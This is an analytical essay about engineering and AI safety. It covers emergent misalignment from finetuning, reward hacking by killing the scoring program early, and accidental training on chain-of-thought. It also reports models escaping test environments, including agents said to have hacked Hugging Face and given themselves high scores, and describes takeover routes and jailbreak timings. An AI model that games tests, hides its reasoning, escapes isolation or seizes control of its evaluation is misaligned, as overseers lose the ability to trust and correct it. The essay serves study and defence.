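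Their other results matter more to anyone who relies on testing. In real training, bad examples would normally be a small part of the data, so Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When 20 percent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when they asked it to format them as Python code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model behaved well when someone said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the trip was for fishing.

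Further training helps, but how much depends on how the model is tested. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and found the same on ordinary questions, but 0.41 percent of answers were still misaligned when the questions used the Python format. Even that low rate could produce many misaligned answers from a widely used model.

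All of this evidence comes from bad examples that researchers generated on purpose. When Wang and colleagues trained models on incorrect material that people had written naturally, they saw broad misalignment only if the model had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. Bad data that gets into training by accident therefore probably causes milder misalignment than examples made bad on purpose.

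Good engineering could remove much of the cause. Developers can scan training code for known vulnerabilities, record where each batch of examples came from, and write tests that resemble both the training material and ordinary conversation. But they couldn't have used these practices to predict the result. No engineer reviewing 6,000 insecure programs in 2024 would have expected that a model trained on them might recommend enslaving humanity.

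### Tests that a program can cheat

Developers often train models on programming tasks and use an automatic test to decide whether to reward an answer. If the test has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it instead of solving the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose the scoring program runs the model's code, then runs ten checks on it, and counts the answer as correct if nothing reports an error. A model can write code that shuts down the scoring program before the first check, so nothing reports an error and the model gets full marks.

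In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the researchers used real programming environments from the development of Claude. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to. Its instructions contained hints about how to cheat, so the study is better evidence of what happens after a model finds a flaw than of how often models find flaws unaided.

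In *Shallow Beliefs*, an independent team (Jose and Stastny, 2026) has since rebuilt the experiment with Llama 3.3, an openly available model. They took 103 programming problems and changed the tests so that only wrong answers would pass. An honest solution would fail, but the model could pass by ending the program early or by recognising each test and returning the expected answer. After 24 rounds of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

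The researchers then gave the models situations unrelated to programming. In one, a company is about to install a system that detects misaligned AI, and the model has information it could use for blackmail to prevent this. In another, a trading assistant learns that its role will expand if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it has a chance to fabricate the violation. Misalignment rose at about the time each model began to cheat, and it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

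Researchers have tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Repair the tests so that cheating fails | Jose and Stastny saw no spread of misalignment |
| Tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable here | The model still cheats, but Jose and Stastny found it about as well aligned as models that never learned to |
| Train the model beforehand on 56,000 invented documents that present cheating as helpful | The model endorses this view when asked, but becomes more misaligned than with no remedy |
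| Give ordinary alignment training afterwards | Anthropic's model behaved well in some contexts and badly in others |

The second remedy, inoculation prompting, was the most reliable in Anthropic's study apart from preventing the cheating. It works on the same principle as the educational control, since a model that has permission to cheat needn't learn to think of itself as a cheater. Jose and Stastny instruct the model that the only goal is to pass the tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes models that exploited a loophole nearly every time with such an instruction and almost never after researchers removed the instruction.

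But inoculation has not worked in every study. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, also from 2026, that found no measurable benefit. Dubiński and colleagues tested it on models trained to give false answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own false answers, the setup closest to how companies train their models, the inoculating instruction became a trigger, and repeating it exactly later still drew misaligned replies 11.6 percent of the time.

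The failure of the invented documents is more troubling, because a developer who had only asked the model what it believed would have concluded that the treatment had succeeded. The documents had worked by every behavioural measure: the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended the view in debate, and approved of its own cheating. Yet its misalignment scores after training ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for models with no remedy. This difference is unlikely to be luck, since only one of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five puts the four highest scores together.

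The obvious solution is to repair the tests, which is ordinary software engineering. The scoring program can count how many checks ran and keep them where the model's code can't interfere. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that such repairs can't fully solve the problem, because every score only approximates what people want, and a capable model will find where the two differ. This argument is strongest for tasks such as giving advice or summarising, where nobody can write a complete test. It is weaker for programming tasks, because the flaws in these experiments were elementary and fixing them stopped the damage.

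Researchers also disagree about how far the damage spreads. Wang and colleagues examined reward hacking on real programming tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. That is a narrower problem than the one Anthropic described, though RAND's list of capabilities includes deceiving people.

### Scoring code that could see the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. They try to keep it away from the program that assigns rewards, because otherwise training can teach a model to hide its cheating. Suppose two models cheat on the same test. One writes "I'll skip the checks" in its reasoning, and the other writes "I'll finish the task efficiently". If the scoring program reads the reasoning and penalises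 the first, training will favour the second, and the cheating will continue without the warning developers relied on.

Anthropic has disclosed that it made this mistake several times. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the cases. In the largest, a technical error exposed about 8 percent of the reasoning texts to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had already exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in far fewer cases, mostly near the end of its training. Redwood Research argues that after finding this earlier error, Anthropic should have changed its development process so that the mistake couldn't happen again.

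Nobody has shown that these errors taught any of the models to hide its intentions. But because of the errors, developers have less reason to treat innocent-looking reasoning as evidence that a model isn't planning harm. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* makes this criticism while thanking the company for reporting the errors openly. The thanks are deserved, since outsiders could not have found the errors.

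Software engineers know how to prevent this kind of fault, which involved no misconduct by a model. They could plant a distinctive nonsense word in the reasoning at the start of every training run and stop the run if the word reached the scoring program. After 1980, NORAD's engineers began using a similar check, comparing each outgoing message with its source. A safety case for a training run could require a check of this kind.

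Anthropic has reported other lapses. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review by the blogger thezvi, lists training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, repeated training on transcripts of models pretending to be aligned, and agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a configuration lapse that concerns deliberate misuse more than misaligned AI. Other companies may have made as many mistakes and said less about them, so this list can't show that Anthropic is worse than its rivals.

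### Faults in the software that serves models

After training, a program called an inference engine runs the model and answers requests from thousands of people at once. To save work, it keeps intermediate results in shared memory and reuses them when two requests begin the same way. If it reuses the wrong ones, one person's request can affect another person's answer.

Ordinary tests send one request at a time, so they can't detect this. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that sends many valid requests with varied timing and looks for anything odd. A language model may give slightly different answers to the same question for harmless reasons, so the tool replays each suspicious case under controlled conditions. It finds the first word where the two answers differ and checks whether both words were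 about equally likely. If so, it dismisses the difference as chance. If one was far less likely, something has probably gone wrong in the engine.

Zhao and colleagues reported 15 potential vulnerabilities after eight-hour runs on two widely used engines, vLLM and SGLang, and the developers have confirmed 10 of them. Brachfeld (2026), writing for the University of Maryland, where most of the team works, later put the total at 16. Seven of the original 15 broke the separation between requests, and the developers have confirmed all seven. In one case, a model confidently gave a value from someone else's request. Another fault let a single user make other people wait more than 1,300 times as long for the first word of their answers, and then stall those answers completely, while the server reported no error.

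A leaked prompt or a stalled server doesn't threaten human life, and a dangerous model would stay dangerous even if the software serving it had no faults. Alan Liu, one of the researchers, therefore overstated the problem when he told Brachfeld that if the serving software isn't secure, "it doesn't matter how safe the underlying AI model is." The faults could still affect safety indirectly. Developers increasingly use one model to monitor another, and a corrupted answer from the monitoring model could let a harmful action through. Brachfeld also writes that users tend to blame the model for such errors. Researchers testing a model for dangerous behaviour could make the same mistake.

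The model's behavior plays no part here, and conventional methods apply in full. The engines are code that people can read, and "one user's request must not change another's answer" is a clear specification. It resembles the separation seL4 enforced between the helicopter's camera and its controls. Speed is the main obstacle. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) identifies the handling of many simultaneous requests as a major source of bugs, and companies share memory between requests because processing them separately would cost more.

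### Models that reached beyond their tests

In 2026, models that several companies were testing reached other organisations. In OpenAI's case, the organisation was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google involved misconfigured tests. In general terms, the engineering fault was a test environment that was less isolated than the people running it believed.

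The remedy is also fairly ordinary. An isolated test environment should block every outside connection that nobody has approved, and a separate program should confirm from inside the environment, before each run, that the block works. Another system, outside the model's reach, should watch for unexpected traffic and stop the test immediately if there is any. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for escapes from test environments and found four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Such a search is thorough, but it can detect an escape only after it has happened.

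Unlike the reversed sign or the exposed reasoning, these incidents also depended on what the models chose to do. Anthropic identified two failings: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't, and it uploaded a malicious software package.

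Anthropic also says that the models' actions stayed within a narrow scope and that they kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given. If so, they were not pursuing power or trying to hurt anyone, and the first of RAND's four requirements was missing. The Next Web replies that this is what makes the incidents worrying, because a system can do real damage while working on an assigned task if it has persuaded itself that the consequences aren't real. Although the incidents give little reason to think that current models want to harm people, they are good evidence that some will break into a real system without such a motive.

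Either better isolation or better conduct would have prevented the harm. If the connection had been closed, the developers would have learned that the model was reckless without anyone being harmed. A model that recognised a real organisation and stopped would have exposed the open connection safely. These two safeguards are not independent, because a model that keeps trying everything is also more likely to find a gap in the isolation. If isolation failed in one test in a thousand, and the model ignored the warning signs in one of ten such failures, an incident would occur once in ten thousand tests (all invented figures). A more reckless model would raise both the rate of isolation failures and the share of them in which it ignored the warning signs.

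Developers may have contributed to the conduct too. A model trained to attack simulated computers in simulated companies for points could easily learn that its targets aren't real. Nobody has established that this is why Mythos 5 reasoned as it did. If it is, the model's apparent misconduct is partly due to its developers, who didn't require it in training to treat a target as real when it was unsure.

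## Would secure software everywhere leave a hostile AI with less power?

Secure software everywhere would leave a hostile AI with less power, because breaking into other people's computers is one of the quickest ways for it to exceed the limits its owners set. But an AI that could persuade people, earn money or misuse access its owners gave it could still do great harm. The world is also a long way from secure software. In 2026 a project led by Anthropic found about 135,000 vulnerabilities, and by October developers had released only about 9,300 patches.

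### What a break-in adds

A model in a data centre can act only through the connections and permissions it has. A vulnerability lets it go beyond these, for example by reading a file of passwords or taking over a server in another country. Removing vulnerabilities therefore limits what an AI can do, whatever its aims, and also limits human attackers.

In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who co-invented the method of training chatbots on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), he said the agents had discovered that cheating was the fastest way to complete their tasks, and realised that they would lose marks if the evaluators noticed. They got out onto the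 open internet and hacked Hugging Face to learn more about how OpenAI was evaluating them. In less than a week they controlled parts of OpenAI's internal systems and were giving themselves high scores.

Christiano thinks an attempted takeover would follow almost the same course. The main differences are that these agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

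When an attack requires a chain of break-ins, defenders have several chances to stop it. As an invented example, suppose a hostile AI has to make three break-ins in a row, and each succeeds half the time. The whole chain then succeeds one time in eight, or one time in 64 if better software halves the chance at each step. But if the AI could try the whole chain twenty times without anyone noticing, better software would reduce its chance of getting through at least once from 93 percent to 27 percent. Secure software therefore works best alongside monitoring that catches failed attempts.

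Companies normally spend on security until the next improvement would cost more than the attacks it prevents. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* argues that the threat of a superintelligent AI could justify spending far more. A model that had copied itself out of its developer's control might find it much harder to take over if engineers had hardened the power grid beyond what weaker threats would warrant. The hardening would also protect the grid from ordinary criminals, so the money would not be wasted if no such AI ever appeared.

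### Languages that rule out a common mistake

Many serious vulnerabilities come from mistakes in handling a computer's memory. Suppose a program written in C sets aside 16 bytes for a user's name, and an attacker sends 40. Unless the program checks the length, the extra 24 bytes overwrite whatever is stored next to the name. If that includes the address of the program's next instruction, the attacker can change what the program does next. A memory-safe language such as Rust makes the check automatically and stops the program if it tries to write outside the space set aside. Rust's compiler also rejects many other memory mistakes before the program runs.

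Google's phone operating system, Android, is a good large-scale test. Memory mistakes accounted for 76 percent of its vulnerabilities in 2019. Google reported in November 2025 that the share had fallen below 20 percent. By then, Google's engineers had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, and they fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. People have had longer to search the older code, which may exaggerate Rust's advantage, but the gap is far too large for that to explain most of it.

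Google got this result mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages, and it left most of the old code alone. This works because years of use have already exposed the easy-to-find flaws in old code. The strategy is riskier now that AI can find flaws that people missed.

A memory-safe language also doesn't prevent errors in a program's logic. In 2026, Anthropic found a vulnerability in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate that shows a website belongs to a bank. A program in any language can accept a forged certificate if its checks are wrong.

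### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic had not released the model to the public because it was so good at hacking. In June it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join.

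Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. After the first weeks, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the partners' software and 23,019 possible vulnerabilities of all kinds in the open-source projects.

Later totals for the open-source scan come from Anthropic's public ledger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck (Garrity, 2026), and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) both follow that ledger. The October totals, which include the partners' software, come from an Anthropic announcement that CNA covered in *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* and Punto Informatico covered in *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli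 più potenti* (2026). The May figure for fixes is from the Cloud Security Alliance.

| Date in 2026 | Software | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Open-source projects | 23,019 candidates | 97 |
| 8 September | Open-source projects | 26,153 candidates | 202 |
| 6 October | Partners' software and open-source projects | About 135,000 vulnerabilities, over 33,000 of them serious | Over 9,300 patches |
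| 2 November | Open-source projects | 37,966 candidates | 217 |

The partners' figures come from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

Open-source projects have done much worse partly because volunteers maintain many of them. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, check whether a fix already exists, write to the maintainers and wait for them to design a patch. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Companies that repair their own code can skip most of these steps. Customers of another Anthropic tool used a weaker model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

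Garrity calls the November figures a "staggering failure". His company sells information about vulnerabilities, but his counts come from Anthropic's records. Those records probably understate the number of fixes. In September, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes when its ledger listed 202, and Garrity has traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic. Even 442 fixes would be little more than 1 percent of the candidates.

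Not every candidate is a dangerous vulnerability, either. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the candidates that the model had rated serious and confirmed that 90.6 percent were real vulnerabilities. But the maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six as minor, with nine still to assess. In September, Garrity compared Claude's severity ratings with maintainers' ratings for flaws that had both. Claude had rated 91.5 percent of these flaws as serious, but maintainers agreed on only 51.3 percent.

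The security expert Bruce Schneier finds something "fishy" in the May figures and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without seeing the details (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, since attackers could use them. But until it publishes more, outsiders can check only a small part of its claims.

Fixing many vulnerabilities may do little against an attacker who needs only one. Suppose a server has 100 vulnerabilities and an attacker has a 30 percent chance of finding each one. If engineers fix 90 of them at random, the attacker still has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one of the other ten. If they fix 99, the chance drops to 30 percent.

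Defenders do better than this if they search with the same model as the attacker, because they will tend to fix the flaws the attacker would have found. They can't rely on that if the attacker has a stronger model. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. A hostile AI that far ahead of the defenders' model might find many flaws they had missed.

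Anthropic has since recommended a different approach, cutting the amount of code an attacker can reach. In OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, a stranger could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before the program checked whether its settings allowed that code to run. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that the next version made about 20 percent of the code unreachable without logging in. This protects against every flaw in that code at once, including any that only a stronger model could find.

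### Proofs for millions of lines

Formal verification can also remove flaws that no scanner has found, but it takes so much work that it has been limited to small programs. Proving seL4's 7,500 lines correct took about 11 person-years, not counting the reusable tools. Linux, the operating-system kernel that runs most of the world's servers, has about 40 million lines. At the same rate, a proof would take nearly 59,000 person-years and fill more than a billion lines. All 5,000 experts in the 2006 estimate would need almost twelve years to finish it, while other programmers kept changing Linux.

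AI is well suited to this work because a proof checker will catch its mistakes. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes the British Safeguarded AI programme's statement that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". The programme is funding projects including Keystone, which aims to prove that the software serving language models keeps different users' requests separate.

Other projects are working on software already in wide use. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* mentions an effort to verify the Rust code of Signal, the encrypted messaging app, and says Amazon applies automated reasoning every time it updates its S3 storage service. Runtime Verification sells verification, so it has a reason to be optimistic, but both are real programs that many people rely on. AI has also become much better at mathematics. According to Infobae's *Un miembro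 del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Christiano said in his second lecture that it had advanced more in October 2026 than in the previous decade. That should help with proofs about software, although these tend to be longer, more tedious and less deep than mathematical ones.

Someone still has to decide what to prove. Suppose a bank proves that its website lets a person into an account only if they enter the stored password. An attacker uses the "forgot password" page to replace the stored password, then logs in with the new one. The proof still holds because the specification doesn't restrict who may change the password. An AI could find the proof in seconds without detecting this gap.

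Specifications can also be very long. The most abstract specification of seL4 has about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as its C code has. At that ratio, a specification of Linux would have more than 22 million lines. A reviewer who read 100 lines a day, 220 days a year, would need about a thousand years to finish it. AI can help write it and look for contradictions in it, but people would still have to judge whether it describes what they want.

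Engineers could avoid most of this by proving only a few security properties, such as that no program can read another's memory without permission. A property like that is short enough for many people to examine. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* argues that such a proof can block attacks nobody has thought of, perhaps even those of a superintelligent system, if the property rules them out.

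Choosing the right programs to verify matters as much as choosing the right properties to prove about them. In June 2026 RAND published a survey of experts in formal methods. It aimed to determine whether such methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on, according to Society Speaks' online discussion of the work, *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, one of the survey's authors, has argued for verifying compilers, kernels and chips.

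Fisher and colleagues, writing about HACMS, also recommended proving kernels and compilers correct first. A faulty compiler can put the same vulnerability in thousands of correct programs, and a faulty kernel can let a model switch off the program that monitors it. Kernels and compilers also have relatively clear specifications.

Work on AI chips is at an earlier stage. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) tries AI tools on one module of an open-source AI chip, the module that receives requests to change the chip's settings. Its open questions include how to stop the tools from inventing results and how to measure the quality of their checks.

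*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field of AI security, ranks formal verification ninth in importance. According to the agenda, AI should make verification practical for many components that were too expensive to verify before, but verification can't eliminate every risk.

### Guarding the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer's monitoring or restrictions. A misaligned AI that managed to send its own weights to an outside computer would also be free of those controls.

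RAND grades the protection of model weights by the kind of attacker it should withstand. Its *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 measures against organised criminals and dishonest employees. The measures address 31 of the most feasible ways to steal weights, and RAND designed them for a company to put in place within six to twelve months.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes the purpose-built Level 5 data centre that stopping the most capable states would take. The centre would have strictly separated parts, formally verified rules for passing data between them, and data diodes (links that physically carry data in only one direction). Engineers could build one now with proven technology. But it would have few outside connections, fixed software and very restricted access, so RAND recommends it for national security and emergency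 response. Companies that update their models often and serve millions of customers would find these limits hard to accept.

A simpler measure is to limit how fast data can leave. If a model's weights take up a trillion bytes and the outgoing link carries 10,000 bytes a second, copying them out would take more than three years. That rate allows several pages of text a second, which is enough for a small group of users but far too little for a popular chatbot.

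Christiano thinks developers should pause progress on algorithms until they can secure their weights and research secrets. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argues that China could otherwise steal a superintelligent model during development, and that the developer then couldn't slow down even if it saw the model going wrong. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying there is a good chance that a very powerful AI would leak or be stolen if its developer delayed its release for safety reasons.

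One of the best arguments for secure software is that it could keep human rivals out for long enough to let AI developers be cautious. This wouldn't require anyone to contain a superintelligent AI. Security would protect a model's weights better than research secrets, though, because employees who move to a competitor take what they know with them.

### Old equipment, faulty chips and real passwords

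A patch protects a machine only after its owner installs it. Many power stations and waterworks use controllers that are decades old. Installing an update may mean shutting down the plant, and the manufacturer may no longer exist to write one. An attacker can also compare the old and new versions of a program to learn what a patch repaired, then attack machines that don't have it.

RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026), which draws on discussions with more than two dozen experts, proposes technical meetings in cycles of four to six weeks. The meetings would review what Glasswing and similar programmes have found and give operators concrete guidance on using AI to check their software. This would be a useful start, but some operators will need new equipment more than advice.

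Hardware can undermine correct software. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of memory so many times that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows, which the program has no permission to change. Proofs about software usually assume that this doesn't happen.

An attacker with a real password doesn't need a software flaw. Anthropic describes an attempt to steal $1.5 million from a bank taking part in Project Glasswing. A criminal got into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to have the money transferred. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview helped detect the fraud, but no patch to the bank's software would have prevented the calls. Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on any particular patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs.

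### Routes that need no vulnerability

Christiano's second lecture was about how an AI takeover could happen. He sees AI having advantages over people in four areas, and secure software would help much more in some than in others:

| Advantage | What secure software could prevent | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Most break-ins through software flaws | Stolen passwords, bribed staff and faulty chips |
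| Politics and persuasion | Messages from hijacked accounts | Paying, deceiving or threatening people |
| Drones and robots | Seizing machines by remote attack | Misusing machines that people had put under AI control |
| New weapons | Remote control of a laboratory's equipment | Hiring people who don't know what they are making |

He expects these advantages to build on each other. An AI might take over one company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies until it had displaced humanity. If the AI had to hack into the first company, secure software could stop this process at the start. But a company might put an AI in charge of its servers, money and staff because it was good at the job, deliberately giving it everything a hacker could want. Careful engineers would give it only the permissions each task needs, though every restriction would make it less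 useful.

An AI could also confuse people about whom they were fighting. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano says an AI could play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, people in the street might not know whether the AI was the problem or the government was abusing its power. This would work even if the government's computers were perfectly secure.

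In *The Coming AI Hackers*, Schneier extends the idea of a vulnerability to social, economic and political systems. He expects AI to find and exploit weaknesses in them, such as a loophole in a tax law. Software maintainers can often write a patch in two weeks, but a parliament may take years to close a loophole.

Christiano says the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50 percent if companies built AI as fast as they could. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. The figures aren't directly comparable because the first assumes a reckless pace that he doesn't expect. He stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion. All three estimates are of AI taking control, which need not mean extinction, although he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

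Even so, blocking the routes through software could make the others harder to use. A program can copy itself to thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes without anyone noticing, whereas people an AI tries to persuade may become suspicious or tell someone else. An AI that had to rely on people would probably move more slowly and leave more witnesses. This protection could weaken if Christiano is right that there may soon be billions of AI agents that think much faster than people, since they could approach many people at once.

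In an older interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman puts the turning point earlier, when people lose the software controls over an AI's motives and activities. After that, the AI no longer has to conspire in secret and can move on to threats, physical weapons and the takeover of institutions. If he is right, securing the code that confines and monitors the most capable models should be a much higher priority than securing the rest of the world's software.

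## Can software quality stop people who intend extinction?

Software quality can hinder people who want to use AI to kill everyone, but only where they depend on software that belongs to someone else. An expert now needs hours instead of minutes to get past the safeguards on some leading models. In a 2025 study, repaired software for screening orders of synthetic DNA caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences. These barriers work best against careless or unskilled people, much less well against a skilled and patient attacker, and least well against a government that develops its own AI.

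### Quality serves any purpose

By the standard definition, a program is good if it meets its users' requirements, even if a user is planning mass murder. If someone builds a system to design and release a pathogen, careful engineering makes the system more dangerous by removing its bugs.

Poor quality has already protected people in this way. In a 2025 experiment, novices attempted laboratory work with help from language models. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later analysed the transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. This means the novices were held back by more than their lack of hands-on experience. This protection is probably temporary. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that the best models were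 up to 90 percent better than human experts at helping people fix failed experiments.

The same is true of weapons programmes in general. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts how anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, in an outbreak that investigators linked to an accidental release from a military programme. Better engineering might have saved them, but it would also have given the Soviet Union a more dependable weapon.

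The objection is correct about the attacker's own software. But a burglar's drill and a bank's vault can both be well made, and the bank is still right to buy a better vault. How much the defenders' engineering helps depends on whose model the attacker is using:

| Attacker | Safeguards on the model | Safeguards elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A user of someone else's model | Trained refusals, filters, monitoring, closing the account | DNA screening, secure laboratories and power grids |
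| Someone running a model whose weights are public or stolen | Only gaps the developer left in the model's knowledge | The same |
| The developer | None | The same, unless the attacker is a government that can exempt itself |

### Misusing someone else's model

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add separate programs that block forbidden questions or answers. A jailbreak is an attack that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on many malicious requests.

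AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert used a publicly known weakness to jailbreak the first for biological misuse in ten minutes. Jailbreaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new kind of attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

Other comparisons show how uneven the protection is:

| What AISI compared | Less protected | Better protected |
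|---|---|---|
| Other malicious requests and biological ones, on the same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| A model with public weights and a well-defended private one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI concluded that the strength of the safeguards depended mostly on how much work the company had put into them. Together, these findings are good evidence that engineering makes models harder to jailbreak.

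The protection is still weak. AISI has tested more than 30 systems and found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it attacked. In February, AISI (2026) announced an automated technique that produces such jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. Seven hours would hardly discourage someone who had spent years planning to kill everyone. However, AISI measured only whether the model answered, not whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

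A company that runs its own model can also respond during an attack by noticing repeated attempts, closing the account and fixing the weakness. All of this depends on ordinary software being switched on and working as intended. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million contractor chats.

### A proof that guardrails must fail

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that developers can never close every gap. His proof appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in May 2026. NIST quotes him as saying the proof shows there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

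Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, builds on Kurt Gödel's theorem of 1931, which says that no consistent, finite set of rules can prove every true statement about numbers. He uses a later version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The argument runs as follows:

1. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless words.
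2. Choose a large number, say a million. Only finitely many programs are a million bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. So there are blocked prompts that only longer programs can print.
3. Suppose a checker could prove this about one particular prompt. Someone could then write a program that searches through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it finds such a proof, and prints the prompt.
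4. That program would need only some fixed instructions and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write down. It would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would have printed a prompt that only longer programs can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never find such a proof.

Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the argument. No checker can prove how long a program has to be to print a certain prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without knowing this, and the argument is about prompts that the policy already blocks. A guardrail that refuses every prompt is finite and can't be evaded, although it would make the model useless.

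*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes the more careful claim that no guardrail that decides which programs an AI may run can block every dangerous program and also let every safe one through. This extends the earlier argument about the program called Judge. A finite blacklist does even worse, because there are infinitely many ways to write a program that does the same harm.

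As with Judge, the solution is to also block much that is harmless. That might be acceptable for biological weapons. AISI notes that a category of misuse may be easier to defend against if it has few legitimate uses. Most customers never ask how to make a virus more contagious, but virologists do, and they would need another way to get answers.

AISI's record of successful jailbreaks is therefore better evidence for Vassilev's conclusion than his proof is. His practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. He wants developers to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover. The aim is to make a new attack cost more than attackers can spend, and his proof doesn't include a method for finding one.

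Making attacks harder is a sensible aim for fraud or data theft. It fits extinction less well, because nobody could recover from a successful attack, and attacks would have to take far more effort than they do now. If a jailbreak took 7,000 hours of expert work instead of seven, one person would need about four years, which would stop most individuals but not a government.

### Running the model without its developer

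Attackers who have a model's weights can switch off the filters and monitoring, and AISI says basic techniques cheaply remove the trained refusals. The developer can't fix a weakness in a copy it no longer controls.

One safeguard that can survive is leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this held back dangerous abilities in open-weight models of proteins without doing much damage to their other abilities. But AISI warned that the effect might not last if someone trained the model further.

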